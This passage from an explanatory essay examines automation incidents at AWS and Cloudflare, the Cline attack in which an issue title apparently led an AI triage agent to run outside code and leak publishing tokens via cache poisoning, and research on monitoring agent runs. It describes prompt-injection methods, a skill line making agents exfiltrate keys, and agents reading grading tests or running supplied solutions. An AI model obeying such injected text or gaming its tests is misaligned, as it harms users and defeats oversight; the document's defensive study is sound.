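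Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer were all meant to make the system more reliable. Each makes sense to a reviewer who considers it separately.

This failure was harder to predict than Cloudflare's because the number of orders in which the steps can run grows so fast. If each Enactor takes one plan, applies it and cleans up, the three steps of two Enactors can interleave in 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 ways, and those of three Enactors in 9!/(3!·3!·3!) = 1,680. The real programs have even more possible orders, because they handle one plan after another for several addresses. Howard said that an automated test might run a million times without hitting the order that causes the failure, and that if it did fail once, someone might press "retry" and take it for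 a passing glitch.

The word "deterministic" also doesn't quite fit the AWS case. Each Enactor followed fixed rules, but the same plans could lead to different results depending on delays that nobody controlled. Unless timing counts as part of the input, the system as a whole belongs in the same cell of the earlier table as the labelling agent. Deterministic automation can therefore be unpredictable because people don't know the full starting state, as at Cloudflare, or because they can't foresee the order of events, as at AWS.

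### Reproducing the failure and checking the repair

Fixed rules did help after the outage, even for people outside Amazon. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) rebuilt a simplified version of the system from Amazon's public text and some of his own assumptions. A model checker is a program that works through every order of steps a model permits and reports any that breaks a stated rule. His model had one Planner and two Enactors, and the rule was essentially that the active plan must never disappear.

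The checker found an order of steps that leads to the failure. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts its clean-up, in which it deletes plans 1 and 2 but keeps plan 3 because it is too recent to delete. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3. When the faster Enactor resumes its clean-up, it deletes plan 3, which is now active. Younas fixed the model by preventing other Enactors from acting between the critical steps.

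Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, reached the same result by starting with a model in which no failure was possible. That model treated an Enactor's work as a single uninterrupted action. When he split the work into receiving, applying and cleaning up, the failure appeared. He notes that such a split keeps Enactors from blocking each other during slow operations, so the simple repair of undoing it would slow the system somewhat.

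Both men knew what they were looking for, as Younas acknowledges, and neither had seen Amazon's code. Their models are good evidence that the published cause is enough to produce the failure, but not that anyone would have thought to build such a model beforehand.

Amazon's own engineers had no model of this system either. They built one after the outage and learned that the original design was correct, but small later changes to the code had introduced the race, so even a perfect review of the design would have missed it. The engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code that had been running, then corrected the code and repeated the comparison. According to Kazuya's transcript, they had validated the repair by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October. The assistant needed supervision because it also reported differences that were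 only simplifications in the model, and in the logs it picked out an early effect of the failure instead of its cause.

Howard said the logs weren't a good audit trail for this kind of fault, and engineers still had to line up the timing of events across three systems to reconstruct it. The plans had long random identifiers, which worked well for machines but slowed down tired people at night. Rerunning a race condition exactly requires a record of the order of events as well as the other inputs.

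An agent's operators can replay the text that caused a bad action, but they can't use a model checker to verify a repair, because the agent has no readable rules to check.

### What Cloudflare changed

Prince promised that Cloudflare would treat configuration files it generates itself as cautiously as files from users, add more global kill switches for turning a feature off everywhere, keep error reports from using up the machines' capacity, and review how each module of the proxy fails. *Code Orange* added a plan to roll out configuration changes gradually. It also identified two places where better error handling could have spared customers almost all of the disruption. The module could have fallen back on safe default values when it couldn't read the file, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed.

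Before this work was finished, a kill switch caused the next outage. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* describes how engineers used one to turn off an internal testing tool, and the change took effect across the network within seconds. Nobody had applied the kill switch to that type of rule before, and doing so exposed a mistake that had gone unnoticed in the old proxy's code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Cloudflare remarked that a language with stricter checks, such as the Rust used in its new proxy, prevents this type of mistake, although the Rust version was the one that stopped in November.

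An emergency control is also an automated change, and one that people rarely get to test. Howard similarly said, when discussing separate fast and slow paths for DNS updates, that a path used only in emergencies may not work when one comes. AWS had a way to stop its automation and used it in every region within six hours, because the same race condition could have occurred in any of them.

In February 2026, a change that was itself part of Cloudflare's programme caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers had automated the manual job of removing customers' blocks of internet addresses. A clean-up task was supposed to use a filter to request only the blocks awaiting deletion. It sent the filter's name without a value, so the server ignored the filter and returned every block, and the task started deleting them all. The change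 had passed code review and tests, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take and didn't cover the task running unattended.

The task removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. At that pace, removing them all would have taken more than three hours. The gradual removal left time to save about three quarters of the blocks, but a person still had to notice the problem. Cloudflare then planned an automatic "circuit breaker" to halt changes that spread too fast or too widely.

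Cloudflare's *code orange fail small complete*, published in May 2026, reports that the programme is finished. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, including data files like the one from November. It monitors the network's health during the release and automatically reverses bad changes. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one. Some bots might then get in for a time, but Cloudflare prefers that to an outage. AI reviewers check all code against written rules and request an extra human review where it seems to break one. One rule bans "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts, and an ordinary text search would probably be enough to enforce it.

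Cloudflare says that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and Cloudflare doesn't mention in its account any trial with a deliberately bad file. It does describe a large drill on 7 April, in which more than 200 staff practised emergency access to internal tools.

Gradual rollout also depends on monitoring the right signals, and each team at Cloudflare chooses which signals count as failure. In November the old proxy accepted the oversized file without returning errors and gave every visitor the wrong score, so a staged release that monitored only error pages would have sent the file to everyone on that version. Counting the features in the file before release would have caught the problem for both the old and new proxies.

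## The Cline incident of February 2026: an agent that read issue titles

An issue title, unlike the oversized file at Cloudflare, can give a new task to an agent that reads it. Cline, a company that makes an open-source AI coding assistant of the same name, ran such an agent on its public GitHub repository for seven weeks. On 17 February 2026, eight days after Cline removed the agent, someone used one of the company's publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of its command-line program.

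### A triage job with a shell

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to write the first reply to new issues. Its job resembled that of GitHub's labelling agent, but its settings were much less restrictive. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent had a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives. The settings printed in Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* also let the agent edit files and fetch web pages, and put the issue's title into its prompt.

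On GitHub, the job could only read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it held directly was the key for using the model. Khan, a security researcher, still found a route from this job to Cline's releases. An attacker could write an issue title that got the agent to run code from outside. That code couldn't change the repository, but it could tamper with a cache of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The job that published a nightly test version of Cline used the same cache. If it loaded files that an attacker had planted, the attacker's code would run in the job that held Cline's publishing tokens. These tokens were for npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, and two marketplaces for editor extensions. All three also accepted them for full releases.

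Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository and reports that the agent ran the outside code in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, so his result may not apply to the newer models that have since surpassed it.

### Why the token still worked

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote three more times, once to Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

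Cline replaced both marketplace tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, staff checked their work on npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. That page didn't list the exposed token.

The next day, an anonymous sender emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline tokens for npm and for one of the marketplaces. Khan passed this on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, and that it had audited all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. That finding was probably right, because Cline's later, longer audit also found nothing before 17 February. But checking past releases could not show whether somebody still held a working token. Cline now requires staff to test credentials after replacing them, for example by confirming that the old one no longer works.

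The unauthorised version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, explains that it differed from the previous release in one file, which had an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline's own program was unchanged. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., almost eight hours later. By then people had downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity.

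The advisory's low severity rating is fair for what the package did, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that a malicious update to the editor extension could have reached more than five million installations. Snyk is a security company and a partner of Cline. Anyone who took the marketplace tokens in January could have published such an update until Cline replaced the tokens on 9 February.

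### What is known about the attacker

Cline has confirmed that someone used the exposed npm token to publish the package. It has not said who that was or how they got the token. The usual account, in which a stranger's issue title led the agent to leak the token, combines Khan's demonstration with public traces.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) collected most of these traces from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own opened an issue in Cline's repository, with a title that closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Over the next three days it opened and closed several more. Between 31 January and 3 February, several runs of Cline's nightly release job failed in an unusual way.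 Khan recognised the pattern because a tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks can produce the same failures.

Together, the traces make a real attack on the agent very likely, but nobody has published a log showing the agent obeying this title or the token leaving Cline's systems. Khan calls the triage job only the most obvious way in. Bargury has "high confidence" that the account's owner took the tokens and later published the package. The evidence that the owner took them is stronger than the evidence that the owner published the package, because twenty days passed in between and the owner could have given or sold the token to someone else. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's post, which can't be quite right because the workflow was gone by then and only the token still worked.

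The attacker may have learned the method from Khan without his knowledge. Khan's copy of the repository was public during January, and from 2 January anyone could read his test issues there. Bargury infers that the attacker was watching Khan's activity. The similar wording supports this but doesn't prove it. Khan denies owning the account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes him as saying he ran his demonstration on the copy and did no overt testing on Cline's repository.

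### What a reviewer could learn from the workflow file

A colleague who had read the workflow file carefully in December, before the job first ran, would have had much of the information they needed, but not all of it.

| What the reviewer needed to know | Where they could find it |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job | The workflow file |
| The agent could run any command | The workflow file |
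| A stranger's text went into the prompt | The workflow file |
| The job shared a cache with the release job | GitHub's rules for caches and the release job's file |
| The nightly tokens could publish full releases | The registries' rules for tokens |
| What the agent would do with a particular title | Nowhere, before the run |

The first three rows were reason enough to reject the file. By default, only people with write access to a repository can start this kind of agent. *Security* (2025), a page of Anthropic's documentation for the software that Cline used, labels the setting that lifts this restriction "RISKY". Rizwan concedes that giving a shell to an agent that reads strangers' text amounts to giving one to every GitHub user. David C recommends that designers assume this and judge a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. A reviewer who takes that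 advice only has to decide whether a stranger may run commands on the machine, without predicting what the agent will do.

But to answer that, reviewers need to know what the machine can reach, and the file was misleading about this. With read-only access to the code and one model key at risk, the worst case looked mild. The cache and the tokens made it serious, and neither appeared in the file. As with the permission change at Cloudflare, the reviewer had to connect facts from separate systems.

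The essay *We cannot simulate AI security research* argues that most reported attacks on such workflows would fail in practice because outsiders usually can't start the job, newer models are harder to deceive, and the job's GitHub token has limited access. Cline's maintainers had turned off the restriction on who could start the job, and the model was still deceived in Khan's tests. The token's access was limited, but an attacker could get around that through the cache. The essay's demand for complete, reproducible tests therefore seems right, but the protections it lists are a poor reason to approve a file like Cline's.

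### The older fault in shell scripts

Attackers could use issue and pull request titles to run commands in workflows long before workflows included agents. GitHub's *Script injections* describes a job that checks the title of each pull request. The maintainers' script contains a placeholder, which GitHub replaces with the title before the shell starts. The shell receives the result as a single text, with nothing to mark which part the maintainers wrote. If the title contains a quotation mark in the right place, the shell runs what follows as a command.

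The repair is short. In its advice on securing workflows, GitHub (2023) recommends storing the title in an environment variable, a named value outside the script, and using only the variable's name in the script, inside quotes. If x is the title, and s₁ and s₂ are the parts of the script on either side of it, the two versions are:

faulty: shell(s₁ + x + s₂)

repaired: shell(s), where s refers to a variable that holds x

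In the repaired version, the shell works out which parts of s are commands before it looks up the value, and the quotes keep the value in one piece. A title can no longer add a command, whatever characters it contains, provided the script doesn't later pass the value to something else that runs it as code.

A scanner can find the faulty version without running it. SonarSource's code checker, for example, has a rule for placeholders that put untrusted text directly into shell commands. The shell's response is predictable because the shell follows published rules and responds the same way every time.

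Finding the fault doesn't always prevent the damage. In August 2025 the maintainers of Nx, a tool for building software, added a workflow with a line that printed the title of each pull request. OSV's advisory on the attack, *MAL-2025-41443*, shows that the line contained such a placeholder. A day later somebody pointed out the fault on X and the maintainers reversed the change, according to *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*. An attacker then aimed a pull request at an old branch that still contained the workflow. Strumpflohner recounts in *S1ngularity* that the attacker stole Nx's npm token and published packages that copied sensitive data from users' machines to public repositories. The packages stayed up for four hours. So a plain shell script, with no language model in the workflow, led to more harm than Cline's agent did. In both cases the first fix missed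 something an attacker could still use, an old branch at Nx and an old token at Cline.

### Why a prompt has no equivalent repair

For an agent, with p for the maintainers' instructions, the expression is:

model(p + x)

The prompt has the same form as the faulty script, and Cline's file inserted the title through the same kind of placeholder. But the prompt can't be fixed the way the script can. A shell determines what the commands are before it fetches the data, whereas a model doesn't separate the two, as David C explains in his comparison with databases. Marking the title as data can therefore make an attack harder but can't rule it out.

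Moving the issue title into an environment variable repairs a shell script, but it doesn't protect an agent, which has to read the variable to do its job. The change can also hide the weakness from reviewers, because the prompt then contains no visible placeholder. For this reason, Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a guide for checking agent workflows, calls environment variables the most commonly missed route for an attack.

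Scanners can still find the path that a stranger's text takes to a model. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that follows text from issues, comments and pull requests into prompts, and from the model's output into later scripts. It can't predict the model's output, so it treats all output as suspect once outside text has reached the prompt. It counts checks on who can start the job as protection, but not an instruction to ignore injected text, because that instruction is in the same prompt as the attack.

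The researchers ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. It found a path from outside text in 881 of them, but an effective check blocked the path in 362. The researchers read each of the remaining 519 workflows and judged 496 exploitable. They based this judgement on stated assumptions rather than live attacks, and *We cannot simulate AI security research* criticises the study for this. The maintainers' replies give the judgement some support. The researchers had received 26 responses by the time they wrote the paper, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

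In 419 of the 496, a script acted on the model's answer. In 103, as in Cline's, the weakness was in an agent with its own tools, and 26 had both. A fixed list of permitted answers can protect a script, but an agent with shell access has no such list.

Two general scanners, CodeQL and ARGUS, covered only 76 and 66 of the 496 cases, even after the researchers specified which inputs were prompts. Both scanners stop following the text once it enters a model. The comparison favors the new tool because it found all 496 cases itself. In a sample of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised, Wang and colleagues found 13 real cases that their tool had missed.

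They also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. The agent still reads the stranger's words, so any protection comes from restricting its tools. A scanner that looks for outside text in the prompt may then find none.

### What the records showed, and when

Signs of trouble were public for weeks. Khan's test issues were readable from 2 January, the imitation account's issues appeared in Cline's own repository from 28 January, and the nightly job began failing on 31 January. After Cline published its advisory, Bargury gave the advisory to an AI investigation tool. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, his first note on the case, reports that the tool identified the account and the deleted issue in five minutes. The tool started from a known attack and Khan's description of the method, an advantage that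 nobody had in January.

Khan regularly checked Cline's workflow runs after finding the weakness, and his post of 9 February pointed out the failed nightly runs. Cline doesn't describe any monitoring of its own, and each sign was easy to overlook. The first suspicious title was visible for only five minutes. The later test issues fell within a range of 86 issue numbers, so they were probably mixed in with ordinary reports. If the agent did install outside code, it used a permitted tool, which would not have caused a permission error. The job's log may also have lacked the agent's detailed output, which the software hides by default because it could expose secrets. Khan had to switch on extra logging in his copy. The failed nightly runs would have looked like ordinary build problems to anyone who didn't know Khan's tool.

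David C expects attackers to need several tries, and advises organisations to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. The repeated issues and failed runs at Cline fit that pattern. Alerting a maintainer to each software installation might have worked sooner, because an agent that answers issues rarely needs to install anything. That would have required a log of the agent's commands and somebody to read the alert, and in January Cline had left even a direct report unanswered.

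Outside monitoring by StepSecurity flagged the package 14 minutes after publication, at 3:40 a.m. in California, but it stayed available for more than seven and a half hours after that. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that the registry's data indicated the package was published with a long-lived token instead of through Cline's usual process. Nx had detected its own bad packages in a similar way, because they lacked provenance, a signed statement of which job built a package. But npm still installs packages without provenance, as Strumpflohner points out, so the missing statement helped investigators but didn't protect users.

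After the incident, Cline matched every version of its editor extension to a tagged copy of the source and a recorded workflow run, and compared its npm packages with the source file by file. It has published nothing comparable for the triage agent, such as a log of the commands the agent ran on 28 January, which could show whether the token leaked through the agent.

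## How much an agent's actions vary, and what that does to anomaly detection

A log of the commands that Cline's agent ran on 28 January would be most useful to someone who knew which commands it normally ran. Anomaly detection compares each run with normal ones, so it works best when normal runs are alike. The keyword rule handles identical issues the same way, but an agent may not. Researchers have measured how much agents vary, both in the tool calls they request and in the programs, files and network connections those calls lead to.

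### The same task ten times

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and sending her a message. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models used ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request, so the differences between runs came from the models and the services hosting them.

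The first measure, tool sequence similarity, compares the names of the tools in two runs. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer sequence)

Suppose the task is to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting. One run makes those three calls. Another also checks the calendar before scheduling, for a total of four calls. The two runs differ by one insertion, so they score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Yagubyan averages this score over all 45 pairs among ten runs.

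The second measure, argument consistency, compares the details the agent passes to its tools. At each step, the score for two calls is the number of details they share divided by the number of distinct details across both. If two calls create a meeting with the same date and time but different titles, they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5.

The agents' tool sequences had an average consistency score of 0.87, and the arguments they passed to those tools averaged 0.69. The sequence score ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for clearer tasks. The agents' closing messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time, so a monitor that compared them word for word would flag almost every run.

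The argument score probably exaggerates the variation because it compares calls by position. In the meeting example, the extra calendar check moves the scheduling call from third to fourth, so the score compares two different tools at the third step. Yagubyan acknowledges this. The models are also several generations old, and every run used a temperature of 1.0, the default for most providers. Newer models or lower temperatures might give steadier results, while real tools would probably add variation because their outputs change.

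Yagubyan also checked whether the runs were correct. Combinations of model and task with a sequence score of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, and the rest 61.2%. Argument consistency had no significant link to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. Task difficulty may explain part of the first result, because harder tasks could make a model both less consistent and more often wrong.

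The conclusion about arguments doesn't apply to an agent like Cline's. That agent had a shell, so each command would appear as a call to the same tool, with the command as the argument. Two runs could have identical tool sequences even if one looked up a file and the other installed a stranger's code.

Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two calls of each run, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there. But even the tasks rated hard took only three calls on average, so runs had little chance to diverge later. An agent that works for an hour could behave normally for its first two calls and read a hostile file on its fiftieth.

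### Why temperature zero doesn't remove all variation

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example of how sampling affects an agent. A customer-support agent can choose among four actions, which the model scores at 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, respectively. At temperature 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9%, and at temperature 0 the agent would always do so.

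The scores themselves can still change slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers that run language models process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. A customer's scores therefore depend a little on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but when two candidates are almost tied, it can swap them. The model then picks a different word and continues from there.

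Thinking Machines asked a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent, the token that differs might be part of a tool's name. Such differences seem to be sparse on commercial services too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers to thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models diverged at only a small number of positions.

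Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version and 26 with the standard software. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. A similar program, vLLM, also has one. According to *LLM-42* (2026), operators mostly reserve such modes for debugging and verification, possibly because they are slower.

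The two programs' deterministic modes also do not always produce identical scores. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of these modes. They compared models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. With one small model, three of the four configurations matched every time, but with another, all four showed differences in every kind of test. They note that a difference in the scores need not change the answer. Their own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a computer-checked proof, but it is slower than the standard software.

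Reuse of earlier work matters especially for agents because they send the same growing conversation back to the model at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that this reuse can change an answer even when the server handles one request at a time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes variation at temperature zero as an open problem and tries further training as a remedy.

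Training can also target the agent's behaviour directly. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for taking equivalent actions in separate runs, then tested them eight times per task at temperature 0. On one set of tasks, the training roughly halved the variation in how quickly the smallest model made progress. But on one task in another set, the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, which would fit three successes in eight runs before training and one afterwards. Its runs had become more alike mainly because more of them failed, so an anomaly detector trained on them would treat failure as normal.

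### Replaying a run and repeating a decision

Investigators can replay a bad run from its records, going through the stored tool calls and results in order without querying the model again, to see what the agent did. They can also repeat the decision by giving the model the same context several times to see what it tends to do.

An exact repeat is possible in principle even with sampling. The software draws its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same series from the same starting value, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal write the model's output as

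Y = D(P(· | S), R)

where S is the agent's state, P gives the probabilities of the next token, R is the state of the random number generator and D is the procedure that picks the tokens. If all of these and the numerical conditions on the server stay the same, so does the output. An organisation that runs its own model can control most of this, but a customer of a hosted service can't choose the other requests in the batch or stop the provider from updating the model. A seed also can't keep a web page or a database from changing, so the tool results have to come from the record.

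Rerunning an agent is useful even when the results vary. Suppose Cline's staff had the full context of a run from 28 January and gave it to the same model 20 times. If the model asked to install the outside code in 15 of those trials, and in none after they replaced the issue title with a harmless one, the title would almost certainly be the cause. Staff would still need the stored record of the original run to know whether the agent installed the code on 28 January, because the model didn't ask to in five of the 20 trials. For a deterministic program such as Cloudflare's database query, rerunning it would give the same answer as reading the stored record.

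### Recording what the agent's programs do

A replay can show only what was recorded. Most agent software keeps a trajectory, a log of the model's reasoning, tool calls and results. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) points out that the smallest unit in this log is a single action. If the agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command and what the script printed, but not which files the script read or which computers it contacted.

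In one example, an attacker adds a line to an agent's instructions that tells it to run a script. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server, then performs the check the user wanted. The trajectory shows one successful tool call.

AgentSpy, the tool they built, records activity at a lower level. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and logs the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests a program must make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to another computer. For the script above, the log would show a file-transfer program opening the private key and then connecting to the outside server, whatever the agent wrote about its own work.

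System calls also leave out some details. When GitHub's labelling agent attaches a label, the system calls would show a connection to GitHub, but probably not which label the agent chose. The tool call includes the label, so investigators would want records of both.

### Three runs of a citation check

Bühler and colleagues reduce each run to the commands, files and hosts it used and the number of times it used each. (A host here is another computer that the run connected to.) They draw this summary as a star, with the run in the middle and one line to each item. To compare two runs, they turn the counts into proportions p within each of the three categories and calculate:

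similarity = Σ min(p₁, p₂) ÷ Σ max(p₁, p₂)

The result is 1 if both runs used the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they shared no items. The score for a pair of runs is the average of the results for the three categories.

One of their tasks gives the agent a list of references, some of them invented, and asks for the titles of the invented ones. The task comes with a "skill", a folder of written guidance and helper scripts. The model GLM-5.3-flash did the task three times and passed all nine tests each time.

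| Recorded activity | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to Crossref | 145 | 125 | 165 |
| Connections to OpenAlex | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Connections to Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Connections to Bing, DuckDuckGo and DBLP | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Uses of the download program curl | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Skill files used, out of 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Runs 1 and 2 each made 175 connections, so we can use the counts instead of the proportions. The smaller counts for each host add up to 125 + 15 + 15 = 155 and the larger ones to 145 + 30 + 20 = 195, which gives a host similarity of 155/195, or 0.79. The similarity between their commands was 0.67. Run 3's commands scored only 0.36 against those of either other run. The average similarity among the three runs over all categories was 0.64.

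In run 3, the agent found only loose matches for three of the titles in Crossref, a register of publications. It then tried two web search engines, whose results it couldn't read, and a script from the skill, which failed because a component was missing. It concluded that the three references were invented, partly because their identification numbers looked odd. The answer was right, but a reviewer couldn't have known from the answer or the tests that the evidence for it was weak.

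Bühler and colleagues repeated the comparison on 77 tasks with three runs each. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model from July 2026, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that included runs of a different task. Across all three models, sets of runs from the same task scored higher than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons.

An agent's runs therefore have a recognisable pattern, although the test was fairly easy because the researchers paired each task with the one whose written guidance was least like its own. An attack may change a run far less than that. If a run were identical to run 1 except for one extra connection, to an attacker's server, its host similarity to run 1 would be 175/177, or 0.99, by the same formula. The harmless run 2 was much less similar to run 1, so a detector that looked for low similarity would flag run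 2 first.

### What passing tests missed

The summaries were more useful to people looking for specific behaviour. Bühler and colleagues took the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test, and two of the researchers read the reports independently. In 16 combinations (18%), at least one run included activity that they considered unrelated to the task. In 15 (17%), the agent reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied.

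Some of these judgements are debatable. The readers counted run 3's web search as unrelated because nobody had asked for it, but a person checking references might well have done the same. Other cases are clearer. In six combinations, the agent read the files containing the tests that would grade its work, and in two it ran the benchmark's supplied solution instead of working out the answer. All eight cases involved one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The readers found unrelated activity in 11 of its 27 combinations but in only 2 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Terra, so operators can't assume that one model's record applies to another.

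### Fixed rules on system calls

For detecting attacks, AgentSpy relies on rules that someone writes before the run. They raise an alert when a program

- reads passwords or private keys,
- changes or deletes files outside the agent's working folder,
- runs from an untrusted location or gains extra privileges, or
- connects to a host that is not on the task's list.

A single system call is enough to trigger a rule, and the alert names the program responsible.

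Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on one attack from each of five categories: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting a service, installing malware and planting a backdoor. In each attack, a line in the skill told the agent to run a harmful script. They ran each task five times with that line and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. They used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because earlier research had found it easy to attack.

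The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the line, and the rules caught 14 of the 18. The rules raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. The four missed attacks were all backdoors. In each, the script had added an attacker's address to the project's settings as a place to send code. This change stayed inside the working folder and contacted nobody, so it broke none of the rules. It would do harm only later, when someone sent code to that address.

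Five attacks and 32 harmless runs are both small samples. A detector that flags 9% of harmless runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 32.

### Learning what is normal

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns its rules from an agent's normal runs. It collects the agent's tool calls at a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, so it works without the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of its two test agents tells patients which hospital department to visit. This agent normally fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks for suitable departments and then gets a checklist from each department.

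The order of the agent's last tool calls can vary harmlessly. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might get the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one. TraceAegis therefore works out which tools belong to the same stage and splits each run into shorter units, here one that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry. A language model then describes when each unit is appropriate, such as orthopaedics for knee or arm pain.

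TraceAegis checks a new run in two steps. It first looks for units it has never seen, such as fetching a department's checklist before the symptoms. If every unit is familiar, a language model judges whether the conditions fit. A run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check and fail the second.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the hospital agent and the same numbers for a second agent, which handles purchase requests. In half of the abnormal runs the order of calls was new, and in the other half the order was familiar but the content was wrong. Their best results were:

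| Agent | Abnormal runs detected | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital departments | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Purchase requests | 93.3% | 94.0% |

For purchase requests, TraceAegis detected all 150 runs with a new order of calls but only 130 of the 150 with wrong content. The researchers also tested it on a system that a technology company uses to find security weaknesses. Colleagues there tampered with the sequence of calls in 140 ways, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them. Liu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms there were in that trial.

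All three agents follow a fixed workflow, so there is a normal order to learn. GitHub's labelling agent can search the code any number of times, so a learned norm for it would be looser. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, so if the training runs include an attack, it becomes part of what counts as normal. The second check relies on a language model that reads the tools' output, and Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in such output can mislead a model used as a judge.

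### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

In the hospital test, 97% of the alerts were real partly because Liu and colleagues used as many abnormal runs as normal ones. Real attacks are much rarer. As an illustration, suppose that one run in 10,000 is bad and that a detector catches 95% of the bad runs. If b is the share of bad runs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

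share of alerts that are real = d·b ÷ (d·b + f·(1 − b))

For a million runs, this works out as follows.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 100 |
| Bad runs flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Normal runs flagged | 9,999 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 90% |

At the higher false positive rate, someone would read more than a hundred alerts for each real one. Catching every bad run instead of 95% would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%, because nearly all the alerts come from normal runs. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of runs that are bad, here about one in 10,000.

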